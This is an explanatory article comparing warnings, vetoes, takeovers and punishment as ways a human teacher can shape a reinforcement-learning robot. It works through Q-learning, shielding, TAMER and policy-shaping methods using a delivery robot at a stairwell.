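# Warning a learning robot before it acts, compared with punishing it afterwards

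## What are guidance, warnings and punishment for a learning robot?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or computer program learns a task by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring the highest total score. On its own, it may need a very large number of attempts, some of which do damage, so researchers often add a human teacher who sends the robot signals while it learns. The teacher can advise, warn or stop the robot before it acts, or praise or punish it afterwards.

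The idea of teaching a machine this way is about as old as artificial intelligence. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces it to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to teach a machine much as one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy's 1959 "Advice Taker", a design for a program that would learn from what people told it.

### A robot at a stairwell

A delivery robot stands in a corridor at the top of an open stairwell. It can move forward, back, left or right. Moving forward takes it over the edge, and the fall is worth −100. Every other move is worth 0.

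The state, s, is what the robot's sensors register of its situation. Each of the four moves is an action, a. After each action, the robot receives a number called the reward, r, which can be negative. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy may name a single move ("at the stairwell, go left") or give each move a probability.

At the start, the robot does not know what the moves are worth. It finds out by exploration, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) contrasts this with exploitation, which means repeating actions that have worked before. A learner must balance the two. Often, the robot takes the action it rates highest most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.1, a robot with four moves still drives forward at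 random on one visit in forty, however badly it rates that move.

The ratings are Q-values. Q(s, a) is the robot's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the robot ends up in, and "max" picks the best-rated action a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The bracketed term is the robot's error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the robot had expected. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the robot corrects at once.

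Suppose all four estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and a fall ends the trial, so no future reward follows. After one fall, the estimate for forward becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−100 − 0) = −50. After a second fall, it becomes −50 + 0.5 × (−100 + 50) = −75. The other three estimates stay at 0, so a robot that picks the action with the highest estimate now keeps away from the edge, except when it moves at random.

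A larger reward later can outweigh a score of −100. If the trial continued after the fall, a move worth 150 were available at the foot of the stairs and γ were 0.9, the robot would come to value forward at −100 + 0.9 × 150 = 35, and it would learn to fall down the stairs deliberately. Some harms should not be traded for later reward. A catastrophe is a harm that no later good behaviour can undo, or one that the designers of an experiment decide must never happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer, here the teacher, finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, they would accept a car driving too slowly while it learns, but not hitting a pedestrian.

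### One step, slowed down

In a single time step at the stairwell, the robot first observes that the edge is ahead. Its policy then selects "forward" as the intended action, which is the action the robot has chosen but not yet carried out. An interval passes before the wheels turn and the robot falls. The robot then receives a new state and a reward of −100. During a second interval, the robot updates its estimates and the teacher can react to what happened.

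Ordinary software sends its choice straight to the motors, so the interval before execution is too short for a person to use unless someone lengthens it. Saunders and colleagues slowed down video games so that a person could inspect every proposed move. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, had a robot name its next move aloud while still performing the current one.

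The signals that a teacher can send fall on this line as follows.

| Signal | Time | At the stairwell | Effect on the robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Before | The teacher points to a lift on the left | Informs: shows a goal |
| Advice | Before | The teacher tells it to go left | Informs: recommends a move |
| Warning | Before | The teacher calls out that forward is bad | Informs: rejects the intended move |
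| Veto | Before | The teacher presses a button and the command never reaches the wheels | Forces, for one move |
| Takeover | Before the fall | The teacher takes the controls and drives the robot clear | Forces, for several moves |
| Praise | After | The robot has gone left, and the teacher enters +1 | Informs |
| Punishment | After | The robot has fallen, and the teacher enters −100 | Informs |
| Undo | After | The teacher sends the robot back to where it stood | Forces, if the move is reversible |

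Guidance, shown in the upper part of the table, is any signal given before an action to influence which action the robot takes. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, makes the same distinction between information "before the fact" and "after the fact". For example, proposing a turn to a robot that has not yet chosen is guidance, while smiling at it after it has turned correctly towards the food is feedback.

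The forms of guidance differ in how much they leave the robot to work out. Pointing at an object doesn't specify a move, so the robot needs some model of its surroundings to work out which moves lead there, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note. Advice to go left specifies the move. A warning against going forward rules out that move but doesn't rank the other three. The teacher can point or advise before the robot has chosen an action, but can warn or veto only once the robot intends one.

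Automatic safeguards can act before or after the robot chooses a move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a "shield", a program that enforces a safety rule on a learner. If the shield acts before the choice, it gives the robot a list of safe moves. At the stairwell, the list would be back, left and right, so the robot could never choose forward. If the shield acts after the choice, it lets the robot pick forward and then substitutes a safe move, which amounts to an automatic veto.

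Researchers do not use these words consistently. Najar and Chetouani found "advice" used for instructions, constraints, feedback and even demonstrations. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) complain that the field's terminology is chaotic. Alshiekh and colleagues call every negative reward a "punishment", but it is more useful to distinguish punishments from penalties. A penalty is any negative reward, whether for an action or for a blocked attempt at one. A punishment is a penalty that follows an action the robot has carried out.

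### Informing and forcing

Signals that arrive at the same time can affect the robot differently. For example, a warning or a veto can arrive when the robot is about to drive forward. The robot can still drive forward after a warning, whereas a veto prevents it from doing so. However, the robot may learn nothing from the veto, because blocking a command doesn't change the Q-values unless the designer adds an update for it.

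*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested whether penalties have a lasting benefit for the learner. The experiments used a two-player version of the video game Snake, in which a collision loses the game. A shield calculated the risk of each available move and blocked the dangerous ones. Some learners only had their moves blocked, while others also received −100 for every blocked move. In the riskier of two set-ups, which rewarded the learner for cutting off its opponent, each trained learner then played 1,000 games with the shield switched off. Learners trained without the penalty won 698, while those trained with it, under an equally strict shield, won 776. With the shield back on, all of them won more than 900.

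So a block during training protects the learner only while the block is in place. Adding a penalty teaches the learner something it keeps after the block is removed, but less than it could learn by crashing. A learner that had trained with no shield, and had crashed freely, won 870 games with the shield off. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* offers a tentative explanation. The shield penalised moves that could lead to a collision several steps later, and a learner may find it harder to connect such a move with the danger than to learn from the crash itself.

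When a teacher takes over the controls, they force the robot's path, and the recording usually becomes training data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one system, HIL-SERL, that stores the teacher's corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience. Another system, Sirius, also treats a takeover as evidence of how much the person trusted the robot at that moment.

Takeovers are harder to place in time than the table suggests, because they can come before a collision but after the mistake that led to it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies takeovers in which an expert takes control when the robot errs and hands it back when that is safe. If a robot veers off its path towards a tree, for example, an expert who steps in just before the crash teaches it to avoid trees, but may teach it nothing about staying on the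 path. Such delays occurred without prompting when Zhu and colleagues collected their data. Sometimes the expert did not react in time or waited to see whether the vehicle would recover, and in some cases the takeover came too late to prevent a crash.

People also take over for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and stepped in when they judged that it was failing or making too little progress. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, according to a reference estimate of how good each action was. A takeover is therefore weaker evidence against the robot's action than a full override suggests.

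### Hard cases

Knox and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a child walking towards a dangerous street. Most adults would shout with strong disapproval, although the child has done "nothing wrong or harmful yet". The shout follows a dozen steps along the pavement, but it is a warning because it concerns the step into the road, which the child has not yet taken. An adult who caught the child by the arm would be using a veto, whereas a shout leaves the child able to run on.

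A learning robot can easily mistake a warning for punishment. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that a person always responds after the event that prompted the response, so a learner has to work out which past action a signal refers to. A robot built to treat every human signal as a reward for something it has just done would record the shout as punishment for walking on the pavement. Broekens argues that a signal about a future action should influence which action the robot selects, and should not count as ordinary reward. Knox and colleagues avoided the confusion by giving the trainer separate buttons for past and intended actions.

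The shout also does not fit neatly into the distinction between observed and hypothetical targets in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024). A complaint that the robot has made the carpet wet is about behaviour the person saw, while a rule against crossing the carpet with a mop is about behaviour that may never occur. The action a warning targets has not happened either, but if the teacher has read the situation correctly, the robot's own policy has just selected it.

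A penalty for a blocked attempt is not a punishment, although it resembles one, because the robot never carries out the action. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, a person who sees the robot propose a catastrophic action substitutes a safe one and replaces the reward with a penalty. At the stairwell, the robot proposes the move forward, and the teacher substitutes the move back and records −100 against forward. With the same starting values as before, the estimate for forward drops from 0 to −50, exactly as it would after a real fall.

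The result depends on how the designer scores the attempt. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider giving the blocked action whatever reward the substitute earned. Forward would then receive the reward of 0 for going back, its estimated value would never change, and the robot would keep proposing to drive over the edge. They argue that the shield has to stay on after training under either rule, because even the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy has no unsafe actions.

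The last case is a punishment that people say warns the robot for next time. After one fall, the robot rates forward at −50, and it turns away when it next reaches the same spot. A signal can come after one action and before another, so its timing has to be judged against a particular action. The −100 came after the fall, so it was a punishment for the fall. On the second visit the teacher sends nothing, and the robot relies on the stored −50. If the teacher had also told the robot, while it lay at the bottom, never to drive towards an open stairwell, that sentence would count as guidance for every later approach, but it would have come too late for the first.

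## Why can punishment not prevent the first harmful action?

Punishment follows an action, so it can only influence later ones. When the delivery robot first reaches the stairwell, nobody has yet penalised any move with −100, and all four moves are rated 0, including the one over the edge and the one towards the lift. A robot with no other source of knowledge has no reason to prefer the lift, and if it keeps trying moves, it will eventually try the harmful one. Punishment alone therefore cannot keep such a robot safe, because it comes too late when the harm cannot be undone.

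Saunders and colleagues argue that a learner without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried "the action (or a similar action)" and learned from the bad result. They restrict the claim to model-free learners, which store ratings such as Q-values but do not predict what an action will lead to. The argument therefore does not cover a robot that starts with relevant knowledge, has survived something similar, or can predict where a move will take it.

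### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Avoiding every unknown action does not work either, because the robot might miss an extremely good outcome, while trying one might lead to disaster. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In its simplest form, a learner faces two actions it has never tried. One leads permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward, and the learner cannot observe anything that would show which is which.

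Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 on every step, Hell gives −1, and standing still gives 0. Over T steps, a learner that goes straight to Heaven collects T, the best possible total. A learner that guesses collects T half the time and −T the other half, which averages 0. A learner that stands still always collects 0. Both strategies fall short of the best total by an average of T, and this shortfall is called regret. In ordinary learning problems, regret per step shrinks towards zero as the learner gains experience. Here it stays at 1 however long the learner continues. Punishment on arrival in Hell would show that the action was wrong, but too late for the learner to use this information.

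Most theoretical work on reinforcement learning assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake, for example by returning it to the start after each attempt or by assuming that every state is reachable from every other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) do without this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider a learner that is guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to end up acting as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. Such a learner has to keep trying everything. They prove that, provided no course of action brings near-maximal reward for ever, every conceivable event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the learner to bring about. Because the learner's own destruction is one such event, the learner ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or so incapacitated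 that it could not destroy itself.

A delivery robot does not need a guarantee that covers every computable environment, so the theorem does not mean that disaster is inevitable for it. The theorem does show that a learner can meet a common standard of success and still end in disaster. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner that has entered Hell counts as successful by that standard, because all its remaining options are equally bad and any choice is therefore as good as the best one available.

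### The stairwell in numbers

Suppose the robot at the stairwell has a learning rate of 0.3 and moves at random on 10 percent of its visits. On the first visit all four ratings are 0, so it picks a move at random and has a 1 in 4 chance of going forward and falling. If it goes left, right or back, it receives a reward of 0 and learns nothing about going forward, so the next visit carries the same risk. The chance of at least one fall in n visits is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 58 percent for three visits and 94 percent for ten.

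At this learning rate, one fall lowers the rating of forward to −30. The robot then no longer chooses forward on purpose, but its random moves still take it over the edge 25 times in 1,000 visits. A second fall lowers the rating to −51 and a third to −65.7, but neither makes falls less frequent. A teacher who stops 95 percent of the robot's attempts to drive forward would reduce the number of falls to 1.25 in 1,000 visits, and would also protect the robot on its first visit.

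| Set-up | Chance of a fall on the first visit | Expected falls in 1,000 visits once forward has the lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment of −100 | 25% | 25 |
| Punishment of −1,000 | 25% | 25 |
| Punishment of −100, and no random moves after the first fall | 25% | 0 |
| Teacher who stops 95% of attempts | 1.25% | 1.25 |

The figure in the first column is 25 percent because the robot does not yet know where the stairs are. Programming it to try left first would help only if the designer already knew that the stairs were not on the left. The figures in the second column depend on the algorithm. A robot that stops making random moves after its first fall never falls again, but it also stops discovering anything new.

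Other methods of exploration take the ratings into account. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe Boltzmann exploration, in which a move's probability rises with its rating:

P(a) = e^(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)/τ)

The sum runs over all available moves a′, and a higher temperature τ makes the robot choose lower-rated moves more often. With τ at 10, the robot still has a 1 in 4 chance of falling on its first visit, because all the ratings are equal. After one fall, the chance drops to about 16 in 1,000 per visit, and after a second to about 2 in 1,000.

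How a learner updates its ratings also matters. In their textbook's section on *Q-learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a program that must cross a grid beside a cliff. The program loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 for a fall, which also returns it to the start, and it moves at random 10 percent of the time. Q-learning settles on the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and its random moves keep sending it over. A related method called Sarsa updates each rating using the move the program actually makes next, including random ones, so it learns a longer path away from the edge. Sarsa does better during learning, but with no prior knowledge it too can discover the cliff only by stepping off it. If the program gradually stops making random moves, both methods end up on the shortest path.

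A larger penalty cannot prevent the first fall, because the robot has not yet received it. It may not prevent later falls either. If a fall costs −1,000, the first one lowers the rating of forward to −300, but a robot that moves at random 10 percent of the time still falls 25 times in 1,000 visits. Under Boltzmann exploration, by contrast, that rating makes another fall almost impossible. A large penalty can also stop the robot from falling deliberately to reach a reward at the foot of the stairs.

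Saunders and colleagues tested large penalties in two video games, Pong and Road Runner. They set the penalty for a catastrophe higher than the greatest discounted reward the learner could collect in an episode, so it could never gain overall by causing one. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners without oversight, which caused more than ten thousand in each game. But the rate did not appear to be falling to zero, and in Pong this was because the learner kept forgetting the danger and having to relearn it. In a third game, Space Invaders, a large penalty was impossible because the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1.

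### Crediting a late signal to the right action

These calculations assume that the −100 penalty arrives immediately and is applied to the "forward" action. A sensor at the foot of the stairs could trigger the penalty this way. But a human teacher needs time to react, and a fast robot may have made several more moves by then.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, addressed the delay between an action and the trainer's response in TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A TAMER program learns to predict how its trainer will rate each action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds, and divided each signal among recent actions older than that, according to the probability that the trainer meant each one. As an example of how human delays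 might vary, they gave a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, which rises quickly and has a long tail. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used the same distribution.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for trainers to rate single actions, so TAMER spread the credit for each signal evenly over what the car had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each. A robot that moved at this pace and divided a punishment of −100 in the same way would assign at most 37.5 points to the move over the edge and at least 62.5 to moves that had done no harm.

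*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) allowed for delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. At the pace of Mountain Car, that window would hold about 25 actions, each with roughly 4 percent of the credit.

A program can still learn well from late signals when it acts slowly and its mistakes do little harm. In the puzzle game Tetris, the program placed less than one piece per second, so nine trainers could rate individual placements. By the third game, their programs cleared an average of about 66 lines. A standard reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone tried for comparison cleared about 30 after hundreds of games.

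In TAMER, punishment can also lead a robot into danger. The program always takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so it tries something new when the trainer's disapproval lowers the current action's rating below that of an alternative. Suppose the delivery robot goes left at the stairwell and the trainer punishes it because the parcel is for an office on the right. Back, right and forward are still tied at 0, so on the next visit the robot has a 1 in 3 chance of driving forward over the edge.

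If a program ignores the delay in human feedback, the feedback may not help it learn at all. In a maze experiment in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), a program that simply added human feedback to its reward learned better than one without human feedback when the feedback arrived immediately, but only about as well when it was delayed.

Late takeovers create the same difficulty. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on three equal-sized sets of takeovers that differed in delay, using a program in place of the human expert. The humanoid's termination score (lower is better) was 2.14 after training on short delays, 4.33 on average delays and 6.69 on long ones. In driving tests with human experts, treating all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, which suggested that some of those steps had been safe.

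Zhu and colleagues did better when they asked the expert to grade how late each takeover had come, on a scale from 1 to 4. On a simulated highway, a method that only imitated the expert failed in 85 percent of runs, for example by colliding or leaving the road. With the grades, the failure rate was 50 percent, and it was 34 percent when the training data also included unsupervised runs. A teacher can therefore repair some of the damage that a delay does to learning, but grades given afterwards cannot prevent the original crash.

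### Learning about a danger without meeting it

A designer can let the robot fall down simulated stairs, where the falls damage nothing, until it has learned to avoid them, and then transfer what it has learned to the real robot. This works only if the simulation contains the dangers that the robot will later meet. Saunders and colleagues doubted that it could for many tasks involving people, which are the tasks where safety matters most, because it is hard to simulate how a person would change strategy in response to a machine. Plaut and colleagues object more broadly to training only in the laboratory. They argue that a sufficiently general system will inevitably meet new situations in the real world and may behave unpredictably in them.

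Human demonstrations are another source of prior knowledge. A robot that begins by imitating a careful person is much safer than one that begins by acting at random. However, Saunders and colleagues warn that any departure from the demonstrated behaviour can be unsafe, and that further learning by trial and error can introduce catastrophic behaviour.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine prior knowledge with prediction. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy learned in a simulator or from recorded data. It also learns a world model, which predicts the state that each action will lead to and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The algorithm can try out dangerous behaviour inside this model. In the real world, it lets an intended action go ahead only if

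cost so far + γᵗ × Q_c(s, a) < d

Here d is the budget for harm over the whole episode, and t counts the steps taken so far. Q_c(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the robot takes action a and then hands control to the cautious policy. The estimate rises with the model's uncertainty. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy chooses the action instead. Suppose the budget at the stairwell is 10 and the model predicts harm of 100 for driving forward. The check would reject the move on the first visit, before any fall. It could also reject the move if the model's uncertainty about what lay ahead were high enough to push the estimate over the budget.

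Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training on five tasks whose real dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on, and on a physical, remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car's final reward was roughly twice that of the cautious policy.

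These results show that a robot can sometimes avoid its first harmful action without a teacher watching. This requires a cautious policy that is already safe, an environment that responds smoothly to small changes, and a model whose uncertainty estimates are reliable. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so it could allow a rare collision. A robot that would break in a fall also needs guaranteed safety in particular states and a way to learn in one continuous run without resets, both of which Wendl and colleagues leave for future work.

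A robot might also learn from near misses. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that a learner can apply what it knows about one state to similar states, less reliably as the similarity decreases. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, use a precise version for the reward r of acting in situations x and x′:

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The rewards in two situations can differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the situations. Suppose that situations differ only in drop height, that L is 1 per centimetre, and that the robot received a reward of −2 for driving off a 2-centimetre door sill. The reward for driving off a 5-centimetre step must then lie between −5 and 1. For a 300-centimetre stairwell, it could be anything from −300 to 296, so the robot learns almost nothing about the stairwell from the door sill.

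This assumption is especially awkward at edges. If the robot earns 0 for stopping one centimetre short of the stairs and −100 for going one centimetre too far, then L must be at least 50 per centimetre. With L that large, the robot can infer very little about the next few centimetres from a safe visit.

The robot can still use its ignorance as a reason to hold back. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that already has a policy that works in familiar situations. On each round, it either follows that policy or abstains for a reward of 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They prove that a learner that always follows the policy on the first round can have infinite expected regret. In their example, the reward for following it is 1 minus a constant L times the distance from familiar situations, and very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make both the average distance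 and the average first-round loss infinite.

The cautious algorithm commits only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and abstains where the evidence shows that committing is harmful. If the mix of situations does not change over time, its average regret per round falls towards zero. This guarantee weakens exponentially as more measurements are needed to describe a situation, so it is most useful for simple inputs. The guarantee also assumes that abstaining is safe, which is usually true for a robot stopping at the top of a staircase but not for a car stopping in the fast lane of a motorway.

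Caution also fails when everything is unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut consider T rounds in which every situation lies at distance T from anything familiar. Committing might be worth 1 each time, or 1 − LT. A learner that commits even once risks losing LT − 1, while one that always abstains risks missing a total reward of T and never learns which case is real. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that regret per round will shrink. A teacher who knew the answer could tell the learner, but the learner would have to ask often enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, without further assumptions, a learner that asks on an ever smaller share of occasions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when a safe policy exists.

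## How can a robot learn from a warning about an action it has not taken?

Suppose the delivery robot reaches the stairwell for the first time and selects "forward", but the teacher warns that forward is bad, so the robot goes left instead. Q-learning has no obvious place to store the warning. To update an action's rating, it needs the reward that followed and the state the robot ended up in. The robot never moved forward, so Q-learning has neither for that action and can update only the rating for left, which earned a reward of 0.

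The designer must therefore decide where the warning enters the program. The warning can change a single choice, train a model of what the teacher approves of, count as evidence about which moves are right, remove a move from the list, or shift the robot's ratings. In the calculations below, all four moves start with a rating of 0, the learning rate α is 0.5, and a fall loses the robot 100 points and ends the trial.

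### Steering a single choice

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people who could send a robot only rewards used some of them to influence what it did next. They then gave a simulated robot a separate channel for guidance, and a second study found that it learned better. The modified Q-learning loop has four steps:

1. The robot observes its state and pauses, so that the teacher has time to send guidance.
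2. If the teacher points to an object, the robot picks at random among the actions that involve that object.
3. If no guidance arrives, the robot picks an action using its Q-values.
4. The robot carries out the action, allows a moment for the teacher's reward, and updates the Q-value of that action in the usual way.

If the teacher points to the lift, the robot goes left, because that is the only move that involves the lift. A warning can use the same loop if the designer changes the second step so that the robot picks among the moves the teacher has not rejected. Either signal prevents the fall because it replaces the robot's ordinary choice, including any random move.

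The weakness is in the fourth step, where the robot updates only the rating of the action it carried out. The rating of forward therefore stays at 0, and if going left also earned 0, all four ratings are still tied. If the teacher is away on the next visit, the robot has the same 1 in 4 chance of driving over the edge as it would without the warning.

Guidance can still help indirectly. If the lift brings a reward of 10, the rating of left rises to 5, and the robot will prefer left from then on. After that, only a random move can take it over the edge, although it has learned nothing about the stairs.

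### Feedback on an announced intention

Knox and colleagues designed a way for Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot, to store the warning itself. Nexi used TAMER to predict its trainer's approval, and the trainer could press a button to approve or disapprove of each move that Nexi announced in advance.

Each press produced a training example made up of the state the robot expected to be in when the next action began, the action it planned to take there, and the trainer's signal. The program allowed for the trainer's reaction time in the same way as for feedback on past actions, then put both kinds of example into a single training set. "Intending the event is sufficient," Knox and colleagues write, so a −1 for "forward at the edge" has the same effect whether the robot drove over the edge or only announced that it would.

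The robot is one step from the edge of the stairwell when it announces "forward". The teacher presses the negative button, and the program stores −1 for driving forward at the edge. If the robot checks its model again before moving, the model now predicts −1 for forward and 0 for the other moves, so the robot chooses another move. The example stays in the data, so it can also protect the robot on a later visit when nobody is watching.

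This depends on the robot predicting its next state correctly. If it is closer to the edge than it predicted, the program attaches the warning to the wrong place. The teacher also has to be quick. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, October 2013) describes further work with Nexi in which a forward step lasted 1.5 seconds and a turn 2.5 seconds. During a forward step, a teacher would have at most 1.5 seconds to hear the announcement, judge it and press the button.

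Earlier praise can also drown out a warning. The 2013 model predicted approval by averaging the most similar past examples of the same action. The number of examples it averaged was the square root of the number available, rounded down, and it gave less weight to examples from less similar situations. Suppose a model of this kind also received feedback on intentions, with each press counting as one example. The teacher has praised the robot eight times for driving forward along the corridor, and now warns it once at the edge. The model has nine examples and averages the nearest three. One is the warning, at −1. The other two are praise from just up the corridor, which a small difference in position reduces from 1 to 0.9. The prediction is

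(−1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 ≈ 0.27

This prediction is still higher than the 0 for the untried moves, so the robot drives over the edge despite the warning. A second warning would lower the prediction to (−1 − 1 + 0.9) / 3 ≈ −0.37, and the robot would turn away. A designer could avoid the problem by giving warnings more weight than praise, or by making the model distinguish more sharply between the corridor and the edge.

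No experiment has settled how much feedback on intentions helps. In 2012, Knox and colleagues reported only teaching Nexi a few simple behaviours, such as facing the trainer, and said they would compare training with and without feedback on intentions. In their 2013 study, one trainer taught Nexi five behaviours using feedback on past actions. The researchers still described feedback on intentions as preliminary work and gave no comparison, and none seems to have been published since.

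A later system, SEED, gives the teacher more time. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023) describes a robot arm that acts through skills, such as picking up an object at a particular point. The program marks each proposed skill on a picture of the workspace, with a dot for the target position and a bar for the angle of the gripper, and a person labels the proposal good or bad. For example, the person rejects a plan to pick up a broom if the dot is too far from the handle. Early in training the robot carries out none of its proposals, and it starts moving only once the person is confident in its decisions. The person has to understand each proposal to judge it, so the method would suit "take the lift" better than a rapid stream of motor commands.

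### Combining warnings with the robot's own reward

Nexi learned only from its trainer. A delivery robot would usually also earn reward for completing its task, so the designer needs a rule for combining that reward with the trainer's feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) compared two rules. Both use a weight w and Ĥ(s, a), the approval that the program predicts for action a in state s.

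The first rule, reward shaping, adds w × Ĥ(s, a) to the reward, so the prediction becomes part of the Q-values. The second, action biasing, leaves the reward and the Q-values alone and uses the prediction only when the robot chooses. The robot takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w × Ĥ(s, a)

Two of the researchers acted as trainers. In each run of 500 attempts at Mountain Car, one of them gave feedback for 10 attempts, starting at the beginning, after 20 attempts or after 60. Action biasing beat a learner without a trainer in every case, both over the whole run and over the last 100 attempts. Reward shaping generally did worse than no trainer. It helped while the trainer was active, but performance collapsed within 50 attempts of the trainer stopping and took about another 100 to recover. Knox and colleagues link the collapse to how the learner passes value from one state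 back to another, which works for task reward but can spread predictions of approval to states where they do not apply.

Suppose w is 100 and the teacher's warning has set the prediction for forward at −1. Under action biasing, the robot scores forward at −100 when it chooses an action, but forward's Q-value stays at 0. Knox and colleagues made the weight fade where the trainer had stopped giving feedback, so that the task reward alone would determine the final behaviour. Once the weight has faded, the robot scores forward at 0 again. Because the warning kept it from going forward, it has no experience of its own to replace the warning. For a danger like the stairwell, the designer would have to stop the weight from fading.

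### Counting warnings as evidence

People sometimes warn a robot by mistake, or press the wrong button. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), introduced a method called Advise that takes this into account. It treats each "right" or "wrong" label as evidence about which action is best, instead of turning it into reward. In the simplest version, the probability that an action is good is

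P(good) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

C is the teacher's reliability, the probability that any one label is correct, and d is the number of "right" labels for the action minus the number of "wrong" ones. With no labels, d is 0 and the probability that the action is right is 0.5. If C is 0.9, one warning makes d −1 and lowers this probability to 0.1, and a second lowers it to about 0.012. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels arrive.

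The robot then multiplies this probability by the one its own policy gives the action, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. On the first visit to the stairwell, the robot's own policy gives each move a probability of 0.25. After one warning from a teacher with a reliability of 0.9, the chance of driving forward is

(0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.0625

| Warnings against forward | Chance of driving forward, C = 0.9 | Chance of driving forward, C = 0.7 |
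|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.6% |

Griffith and colleagues' own version also assumes that only one action is right in each state, so a warning against driving forward counts in favour of the other three moves. One warning at a reliability of 0.9 reduces the chance of driving forward to 3.6 percent. Neither version gives the teacher a veto. A robot given one warning at each of a thousand unfamiliar stairwells would still drive into dozens of them.

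Griffith and colleagues built Advise for labels that arrive after an action, so using it for intended actions is an extension. The formula only counts labels and works the same way for both, but the robot would also have to show its intended action and wait for a label. Without that change, Advise, like punishment, cannot prevent the first undesirable action. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) makes this point about policy shaping in general, because the learner has to infer the teacher's judgement from feedback. *The Actor-Advisor* instead uses a program that can advise the learner at every step before the learner chooses an action. Advice that names one action with certainty can stop the learner or redirect it.

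Advise keeps its labels, so a warning still counts on the next visit. A mistaken warning is easy to reverse, because one "right" label cancels one "wrong" label. The robot's own experience can also outweigh it. A single warning at a reliability of 0.9 cuts the probability of driving forward, relative to that of each other move, to one-fifth of what it was. Under Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 1.5, a Q-value 2.4 points higher than the others would cancel this effect. But experience can outweigh a correct warning too. If the robot wrongly expects a reward of 3 at the foot of the stairs, it will be more likely to drive forward than to make any other single move.

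Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the result without a teacher and 1 is the best possible. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while a method that converted the same labels into rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80 percent of the time, Advise scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but slightly lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17).

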